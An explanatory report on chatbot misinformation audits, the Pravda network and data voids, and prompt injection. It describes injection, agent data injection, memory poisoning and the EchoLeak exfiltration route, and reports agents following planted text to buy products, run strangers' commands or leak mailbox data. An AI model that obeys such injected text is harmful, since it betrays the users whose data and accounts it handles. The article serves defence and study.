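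Cutting the income from fake engagement could do more against commercial operators. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms pay nothing for content that swarms promote, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. If fake views no longer moved a post up the rankings, the Malaysian platform would have had much less to sell. Platforms may resist because inflated activity can raise their revenue. A government that forced them to act could use the same powers against its critics. These measures would also do little to stop Russian or Iranian state institutions, which spread propaganda for political reasons rather than profit.

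## False claims that reach people through chatbots

A chatbot can pass on a false claim even when no propagandist is using it. The potential audience is large. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey use chatbots for news. Audits of leading chatbots have found problems in 5% to 45% of answers. The results vary largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

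### How a chatbot comes to state something false

Sometimes the model invents the claim, which researchers call hallucination. A language model always produces a next token, whether or not its training text contained the relevant fact. If it never learned the date of a court ruling, it may still produce one, because a date usually comes at that point in the sentence. *New sources of inaccuracy* contrasts this with human misinformation, which researchers usually trace to bias, motivated reasoning or an intent to deceive.

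A model can also repeat errors from its training data, and it is more likely to repeat an error that appears on many web pages. Its knowledge goes out of date too. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes tests in which models that relied on built-in knowledge scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 as fact-checkers, out of a perfect 1. They still did poorly with web search, and high-quality evidence helped most.

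Finally, a chatbot can retrieve a false page and summarise it. In an example from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

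The same false sentence could come from any of these routes. If it still appears with web search turned off, retrieval isn't the cause. If several chatbots give the same false answer, invention is unlikely, because separate models would rarely make up the same details. Even with search on, a model can add things its sources don't contain. A Washington University in St. Louis study cited by NPR found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims only lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

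### NewsGuard's tests of false news claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly picks ten false claims that are spreading online and tests the leading chatbots on them. It presents each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it (Dataconomy, *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses*, 2025). In the June 2025 results for 11 chatbots, 94 of the 330 answers repeated the false claim, 38 gave no information on it and 198 debunked it (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025).

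NewsGuard's best-known result comes from *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. But NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) also gives a broader failure rate that includes non-answers, and this fell from 49% to 35%. Together, the two rates show what changed:

| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
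|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, and users got more correct answers as well as more false ones. The share of the chatbots' answers that were false rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the one in the headline.

In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard's latest published round, in May 2026, again tested 11 chatbots on ten claims, but the results are only in a report that readers have to request.

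With only ten claims, the rate can change between rounds because some claims are harder to check than others. Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. Mistral's rate was 37% in both 2024 and 2025, which corresponds to 11 of 30 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from 22% to 54%.

### Other audits

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about every narrative. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the answers met this standard.

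The chatbots also challenged the false claims more often than ordinary search results did. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This favored the search engines, because a reader might never open the one good link. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as the share of all answers that are false, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between chatbots and search engines.

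The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC asked chatbots about news and current affairs in general, rather than about claims they already knew to be false. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. That figure includes correct statements with a missing or misleading source, although it is often mistaken for a rate of false answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had the highest overall rate, 76%, mainly because of poor sourcing. The journalists knew the news well, but they worked for organisations whose reporting the chatbots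 use, which may have made them strict about attribution.

The study was the second round of research that the BBC began earlier in 2025. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

The wording and language of a question also affect the results. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested 300 queries in five languages and found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of answers. The share rose from just over 10% for neutral questions to almost 25% for questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that chatbots did much worse on questions about emerging news when the questions were flawed. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues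 (2025) audited chatbots in seven languages and found that they made a false claim or gave no response over half the time in Russian and Chinese.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of more than 150 pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

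One explanation for this volume is "LLM grooming", in which propagandists publish in bulk so that chatbots will absorb their claims. NewsGuard argued for this explanation in March 2025 after testing ten chatbots on claims from the network. According to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*, the chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of answers, debunked it in 48% and gave non-responses in 18%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

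*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation: data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If a user asks about such a topic, the chatbot's search may find only a Pravda page. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some claims even though chatbots had flagged them as disinformation.

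They then ran their own test in April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in both Britain and Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. All of these references came from narrow questions:

| Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda reference |
|---|---|---|
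| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda on all kinds of questions. The pattern supports the idea that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids. But even with 416 answers, the evidence is limited, because there were only three broad questions and almost all the references came from Copilot.

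The test provides less evidence about why chatbots repeat false claims. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Of the 34 answers with Pravda references, only four used them to support the falsehood, and the other 17 false answers cited no Pravda site. A claim that a model had absorbed in training would probably appear without a citation, so counting citations can't rule out grooming. The 17 answers could also have come from other websites or been made up.

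### Evidence on grooming and data voids

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. Such quick corrections suggest that the chatbots had retrieved new pages, because a model's weights normally don't change within days. The data void explanation predicts this, since the error disappears once a reliable page exists.

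NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. In May 2025, chatbots repeated Pravda claims or gave no answer 24% of the time, down from 52% in March. Such a fast drop suggests changes in search results or filters more than in training data, though the claims tested may also have been easier.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) shows that bulk publishing isn't necessary to get a page into chatbot answers. The researchers created 56 data voids and published one page for each. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro used, cited or listed the planted page in 31% of answers, and in 42% when the page was on a more visible website. Sceptical questions lowered the rate only slightly. The experiment assumed that users already had a reason to ask about the topic, which a real propagandist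 would have to give them.

The chatbots gave a warning with only 27% of the planted content they cited or used. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, about two thirds of the answers that mentioned Pravda without supporting its claim included a caution or a link to known disinformation. The rates may differ because the Pravda claims resembled known propaganda, while little or nothing contradicted the planted pages.

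The main evidence that models absorb Pravda content during training comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, a disinformation research group, found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, along with signs that models had ingested it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding the network's domains from its training data because of this threat. But finding an article in an archive doesn't show that it changed any model's answers. Tracing a claim to Pravda is also difficult because the network copies material available elsewhere.

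A better test would turn off web search and compare how models trained with and without Pravda's pages respond to claims that spread mainly through the network. For now, data voids are the better-supported explanation of why chatbots cite Pravda, and the effect of its articles on models' weights is uncertain.

The two explanations are also compatible. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda is deliberately exploiting data voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. DFRLab considers it almost certain that Pravda is meant to influence language models. If so, the network could succeed on obscure questions even if its bulk publishing has no effect on training.

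### When a misleading page is an attack on the model

A useful way to distinguish disinformation from prompt injection is to check whether the text makes a false claim or gives the model an order. Guerra and colleagues use the example of a fictional supplement called Ulvexa. A page that falsely claims Ulvexa is safe for children would mislead a parent who read it in much the same way as it misleads a chatbot. If the author knows the claim is false, the page is ordinary disinformation. Text telling the chatbot to recommend Ulvexa and hide any warnings would be prompt injection, because it isn't meant to persuade a human reader.

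By this test, an ordinary Pravda article is disinformation, even if it is meant for a machine to read. Publishing such articles to corrupt a model's training is harder to classify. Alyukov and colleagues describe such grooming as a form of data poisoning, which security specialists treat as an attack on the model. Yet each article may contain nothing but false claims. In that case the attack is the attempt to change the training data, which can't be identified from the text of a single page.

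A chatbot that ignored every order in a web page would still repeat a false claim if it found nothing better, so it also has to judge its sources or tell the user that it found very few. Blocking known propaganda sites helps too, but DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users add to posts on X. The network's claims can therefore reach a chatbot through sites that no developer would block. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once those articles are in the training data.

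## What prompt injection is and why models are open to it

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text that it should only have processed as data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, often to override the developer's instructions or reveal the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in third-party content, such as an email or a tool result. The victim is then the person using the application, who may only have asked for a summary.

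The word "should" in this definition refers to authority. A company's email assistant has to follow instructions from the developer who built it and the worker who uses it. A stranger who emails that worker has no authority to give the assistant orders.

### How the idea developed

According to Rijo, the company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and called it command injection. It became public in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and write a joke phrase, and GPT-3 wrote the phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but GPT-3 still followed the instruction in the text.

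The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He thought it mattered because companies were building products by joining users' text to their own instructions. Within days, people were attacking a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president.

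These attackers wrote to the model themselves, and the main result was embarrassment for its owner. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker didn't need to use the application at all. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and hidden text on the page changed the chatbot's behaviour. An attacker could also send the text by email or trick users into pasting it into a chatbot. The paper listed possible consequences, including stolen data, false summaries and emails that spread from one assistant to the next.

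*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that Greshake and colleagues did most of their experiments by hand, on test systems they had built. They showed that indirect injection was possible, but not how often it would work. Later benchmarks measure its success rate. Rijo describes StakeBench, a June 2026 test of two web agents, in which direct injection succeeded more than 79% of the time and indirect injection between 42% and 68%. In one kind of failure, the agent disadvantaged a competing seller but still gave the shopper an acceptable recommendation, so the shopper had no reason to suspect anything.

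### One sequence of tokens

Suppose the worker asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains a hidden instruction. The software assembles a context window roughly like this, from top to bottom:

| Part | Author | Contents | Proper status |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Rules for summaries and attachments | Instruction |
| Request | Worker | A request to summarise the morning's mail | Instruction |
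| Email header | Mail server | The sender's address and the date | Trusted record |
| Visible email text | Stranger | A question about an invoice | Material |
| Hidden email text | Stranger | A sentence telling the assistant to forward certain messages to an outside address | Material |

The model doesn't receive the last column. The software joins the contents into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates the next token from that sequence, with no separate input for instructions. The same weights process the developer's rules and the stranger's hidden sentence, and both affect which token comes next.

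The software adds markers to show each part's role, such as system, user or tool. Developers train models to follow instructions in system and user text, and to treat tool text only as information. But the markers are tokens too, so they change the probabilities of possible continuations without ruling any out. If the hidden sentence closely resembles a user's request, the most probable continuation may be a command to forward the mail.

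In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the markers matter. They put identical passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they marked users' messages as tool output, the style of the text outweighed the marker, and the classifier still gave the user role a probability of 76–88% on average and the tool role no more than 20%.

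They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, keeping the command the same and changing the text around it. The success rate was 2% when the classifier rated the command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The surrounding text may have affected the success rate in other ways, but the link between the classifier's rating and success remained after the researchers controlled for the role claimed in that text.

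A model can misjudge the source of a command and still not carry it out. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, standard injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against most models and 26% of the time against one. The researchers think models resist mainly because they recognise familiar attacks, and that a new kind of attack can therefore get through. Their measurements of internal activity cover only models with roughly 20 to 120 billion weights, and larger models may distinguish more clearly between roles.

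*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the problem is architectural and that a better system prompt can't remove it. Goodside's failed warning in 2022 was an early sign of this, since it was only more text in the same sequence.

### Jailbreaking

Willison (2024) complained that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* (maxime.sh) reproduces definitions in which jailbreaking means trying to get past a model's built-in safety filters, while prompt injection means attacking an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Willison doesn't count an attack as prompt injection unless the application joins the two.

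The two attacks break different people's rules. A user who gets weapon-making instructions from a chatbot through a role-playing story breaks the model developer's rules. That user is the attacker and knows what is happening. An attacker whose email makes an assistant forward a worker's mailbox violates the wishes of the worker and her employer, and also deceives the worker, who thinks the assistant is only summarising her mail.

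Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* was written by someone who used to hold the same view but changed position. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists the two attacks separately.

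Grouping prompt injection with jailbreaking makes some sense, because both manipulate a model through carefully written text, and a user who overrides an application's system prompt may be trying to do both. But a model that refuses every dangerous request could still be open to prompt injection. Forwarding an email, for example, is an ordinary action that the developer built the assistant to perform, and it becomes harmful only because the wrong person asked for it.

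### Training-data poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker gets text into the training data to change the model's weights, and the effect can then appear in any user's conversations with the model. Prompt injection doesn't change the weights. It acts when the model reads the text and normally ends when the text leaves the context window, although Greshake and colleagues warned that an injected instruction could last longer if the application copied it into a stored memory.

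The same web page could do both if a chatbot retrieves it today and a developer collects it for training next year. Turning off web search helps tell the two effects apart, as it does with false claims.

The names of attacks don't always follow this division. The 2023 survey of vulnerabilities discusses "virtual prompt injection" alongside indirect injection, but the virtual kind is poisoning because it happens at training time. People also sometimes call documents in a company's search index "poisoned", but a hidden command in such a document is an injection.

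Greshake and colleagues considered prompt injection similar in concept to planting backdoors in models, but easier to carry out. It takes less technical skill and money, and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. An attacker can simply send an email instead of planting text and waiting for a developer to train a model on it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps delete or copy the whole database.

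Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains, so the name can't become part of the command.

Willison named prompt injection after this flaw and hoped for the same kind of fix, an interface with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, but injections in the data input still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted having "no idea" how to reliably prevent it. By April 2023, Willison thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

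The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a fuller version of this argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it makes people expect a complete fix. A database processes commands and values differently, so software can keep them separate, but a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to prioritize instructions, or they can mark which text is data, but the underlying technology doesn't make that distinction. He therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

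David C prefers to call the model a confused deputy, an older term for a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers should limit what a deceived model can do, and avoid using language models where they can't accept the remaining risk.

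This argument applies most directly to a single model that reads everything in one context window. Developers can enforce a separation outside the model, for example by giving untrusted text to a second model that can't change the main model's instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes this isolation as effective, but it adds complexity and makes it harder for an agent to combine information from different sources. Future models might also learn to track where text came from. Ye and colleagues treat this as an open research question, and David C's claim that no distinction exists inside the model is about current systems.

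Even if language models separated instructions from data better, they would still sometimes have to judge which text is an instruction, whereas a programmer decides in advance which part of a database query is the command. For example, a worker may tell her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email asks, so text in an email can be a legitimate instruction. Whether the assistant should follow a sentence then depends on who sent it and what the worker meant. A fixed rule that email is always data would make the assistant much less useful.

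### When the service itself sends the instruction

The attacker is typically a criminal who plants text on someone else's website or sends it by email, but in a case that became public in December 2026, the text came from the service the agent was using.

A developer's AI agent had been querying Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, for about an hour through the company's official command-line tool. On the night before 1 December, according to KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026), the service began returning a long error message with instructions for the agent to send back data. The requested data included the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). According to the message, the service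 would refuse the request without the data and give further access in return for it.

Alibaba Cloud said on 2 December that a high rate of calls had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer later got the same message after a single request. The developer sent no data, and there is no evidence so far that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any.

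This case shows that an injector need not be a criminal or an outsider. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), makes the usual assumption that tools and online services are trustworthy and only the content strangers post there is malicious. Alibaba Cloud's message falls outside that threat model but still meets the definition of indirect prompt injection. It was a tool result, which the agent should have treated as data, but its author wanted the agent to follow it as an instruction. No agent is known to have complied, so it was strictly an attempted injection.

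The company's security motive matters when judging its conduct, but it doesn't change how the message was meant to work. An injection can also be accidental. Greshake and colleagues mention incidents in which retrieved text set off unwanted behaviour this way.

A harder objection is that services routinely give agents legitimate instructions, such as error messages telling them to slow down or log in again, and a useful agent follows them. The difference is in what the service has authority over. Alibaba Cloud can set conditions for using its servers and could have refused the requests, but it has no authority to make somebody else's agent collect data from the user's computer. The developer pointed out that the queries needed none of that data. The agent could properly have told the user what the service had asked for and left the decision to them.

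Checking where a message came from doesn't establish whether its instructions are safe to follow. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, but The Hacker News notes that this shows only that the response came from the provider's systems.

### False data instead of a false order

Choi and colleagues studied what they call agent data injection, in which the attacker disguises text as a trusted record, such as the name of a comment's author or the result of an earlier check. The text contains no instructions to the model. The agent continues with the user's task but acts on false information.

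They define the attack by comparing it with ordinary prompt injection. Let $I$ be the instructions from the developer and user, $D_T$ the trusted data, such as a sender's address recorded by the mail server, and $D_U$ the untrusted data, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds text $A$ to the untrusted data, and the sign $\Vert$ means that two pieces of text are joined. If an ordinary injection succeeds, the model's output is almost the same as if $A$ had been among the instructions:

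$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, D_T, D_U \Vert A) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \Vert A, D_T, D_U)$$

If agent data injection succeeds, the output is almost the same as if $A$ had been among the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, D_T, D_U \Vert A) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, D_T \Vert A, D_U)$$

In one demonstration, a user asked a web agent to summarise product reviews. The agent tried to load more reviews, but a false entry in one review led it to press the button that bought the product. In another, a user told a coding agent to apply a fix only if it came from a project's maintainer. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for a maintainer's and ran the stranger's command. The researchers demonstrated attacks on products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all three companies acknowledged the reports.

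Asking the user for confirmation didn't reliably help. The coding agents showed their reasoning before running a command, but the reasoning contained the same mistake about who had written the comment, so a user would probably have approved the command.

Choi and colleagues then compared the two kinds of attack on an agent running GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and other services. With no defences beyond the model's own training, ordinary injections succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts and agent data injections in 49.1% of 108. The test doesn't show that false data is always so much more effective than false orders, because the data injections were new, while the ordinary ones came from an existing public benchmark and were of a type that developers had spent years training models to resist.

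Choi and colleagues classify agent data injection as a kind of indirect prompt injection. Taken literally, the definition of prompt injection excludes it, because the model doesn't follow the attacker's text as an instruction. Willison's test would include it, since the application joins trusted and untrusted text, and so would David C's idea of a confused deputy. The choice of label matters less than the mistake that the model makes, which also separates both attacks from ordinary false claims. An email to the office worker could cause any of the three:

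| What the stranger's email contains | The model's mistake | Name |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim that a supplier has changed banks | It accepts a stranger's claim as true | Misinformation |
| Text that passes for a separate email from the finance director | It mistakes a stranger's text for a trusted record | Agent data injection |
| A hidden sentence telling the assistant to forward the mailbox | It mistakes material for an instruction | Indirect prompt injection |

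Agent data injection is closer to prompt injection than to misinformation. A false claim can mislead a reader who knows who made it, but agent data injection works only if the model treats the text as coming from a more trusted source than it did. A tool that looks for instructions will miss it, however. In the same experiment, a filter for injected instructions flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 data injections.

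## How prompt injection leads to stolen data

Whether an assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's email leaks data depends on what it can read and where it can send information. Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection can be used to steal data from real products, and vendors have usually fixed the flaws before criminals were known to use them. Public cases with a confirmed victim are much rarer than these demonstrations.

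### The three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three capabilities. The email assistant has all of them:

- It has access to private data, because it can search the worker's mailbox and the company's documents.
- Untrusted content reaches it, because it reads whatever strangers send her.
- It can communicate externally, because it can send email.

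Each condition corresponds to one step of the theft. The assistant has to read the attacker's text, collect private data as the text directs, and get that data out:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{collect} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{get out} \mid \text{collect})$$

If a developer completely removes one condition, one factor becomes zero and so does the product. An assistant that meets all three conditions can still resist a particular attack, because models don't always obey injected text. The conditions are useful because a company can check them without knowing how its model will react to an untried attack.

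It is easy to meet all three conditions by accident. Many people connect tools to their assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a model use tools from different suppliers. A tool that reads private files and one that fetches web pages may each be safe alone, but together they can meet all three conditions. Sometimes a single tool meets them all. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP tool, which could read public bug reports written by strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes.

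A way to send data out is also harder to recognise than the other two conditions. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to load an image from another website. Loading the image sends a request to that site, and the address in the request can contain stolen text. A link can do the same if the user clicks it.

### What can go wrong without all three

Removing a condition prevents this kind of theft but leaves other harms:

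| Condition removed | The email assistant's new limits | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It sees only the new email, not the mailbox or company files | A stranger can make it send scam messages in the worker's name |
| Untrusted content | It reads only text that the worker or her company wrote | It can still make mistakes or leak data without an attack |
| A way out | It can't contact anything outside the company | A stranger can make it delete messages or give a false summary |

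The second row is the hardest to achieve. Limiting the assistant to mail from colleagues wouldn't be enough, because a criminal can hijack a colleague's account or a colleague can forward a stranger's message. The worker would also lose the assistant's help with most of the mail she gets from customers and suppliers.

An assistant that cannot send data out can still do harm by misleading the worker who uses it. If a stranger's email makes it falsely report that a supplier has new bank details, she may send money to that account herself. An agent can also take a harmful action without revealing any secrets. For example, a shopping agent bought a product when its user had only asked for a summary of reviews.

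### Corrupted memory

Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so an injected instruction can outlast the conversation it arrived in. Researchers at the security company Varonis demonstrated this in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, using a set of flaws they named CoSnitch.

According to the United Nations University (UNU), Copilot could write an attacker's instructions into its memory when a user merely asked it to summarise a malicious web page. The instructions survived a change of password, a sign-out or a switch to another device, and remained until the user found and cleared them in the memory settings. Until then, the attacker could influence later answers, for instance by making Copilot leave out information or describe a security warning as harmless.

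None of this requires a way to send data out. Memory also allows the three conditions to occur at different times. An assistant might save an instruction from a malicious page on Monday, when it has no private data open, and follow it on Thursday while working on a contract. By then the instruction looks like one of the user's own preferences, and the page is no longer in the context window.

Attackers could also have used CoSnitch to steal data directly. Breached.company reports that if a victim clicked one link, an attacker could take data from their connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 18 August 2026. There is no evidence that criminals used them, and the business version of Copilot was not affected.

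### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot. Copilot answers questions by retrieving material from the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, so by design it had access to private data and was exposed to untrusted content. Researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract the data and told Microsoft in January 2025.

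SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attack in which the attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. The email could come from any address, and it stayed in the mailbox until the victim asked Copilot about a subject it mentioned, such as the company's rules on leave. Copilot then retrieved the email, followed the instructions and sent information to the attacker's server.

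An ordinary phishing email works only if someone opens it and clicks. With EchoLeak, Copilot opened the email during its search, and the victim's browser automatically requested an image while displaying the answer. The request went to a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact, and that service contacted the attacker's server. Security specialists call this a zero-click attack, although the victim still had to ask Copilot about a subject that made it retrieve the email. The researchers made this likely by covering several common office subjects in one email.

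Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context window, including the conversation so far, any emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker therefore couldn't copy the whole mailbox. But the attacker instructed the model to choose the most sensitive information available, so they didn't need to know what was there.

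Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. An outside email should not determine what happens to an internal contract. The term is more precise than "prompt injection" because it identifies which data the attacker's text should not have been able to affect.

The attack got past all of Microsoft's defences, which included a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, filters that removed outside links and images from answers, and limits on which sites the browser could contact. According to Ravia, customers couldn't have protected themselves through Copilot's settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it published an advisory on 11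 June.

GCVE (2025) reproduces the public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, which lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations judged that an attacker could work remotely, without an account or any action by the victim, and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data. Under the standard scoring formula, the first of Microsoft's additional judgments raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the second raises it to 9.3.

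Neither score means that anyone used the flaw. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check this, but Microsoft runs the service and is in the best position to know. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack, because the attacker could also use the email to tell Copilot not to cite it as a source.

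Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, but Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be right, because the method of getting data out was familiar, but the earlier attacks usually needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or could take only limited data.

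### More products in 2026

Researchers kept finding similar flaws, several of which needed only one click. In January 2026, Microsoft fixed Reprompt, a flaw Varonis had found in Copilot Personal. The attack began when a user clicked a link in an email. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack took the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

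Varonis reused the approach in SearchLeak, an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June. The feature was supposed to have stronger safeguards than the consumer product. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but that its numerical score was only 6.5, because the victim had to click. In the scoring formula, a required click would lower the database's score for EchoLeak from 7.5 to the same 6.5. This seemingly small reduction may be about right, because around one in ten university staff clicked on personalised phishing even after a warning, so an attacker with a long list of targets can expect some clicks.

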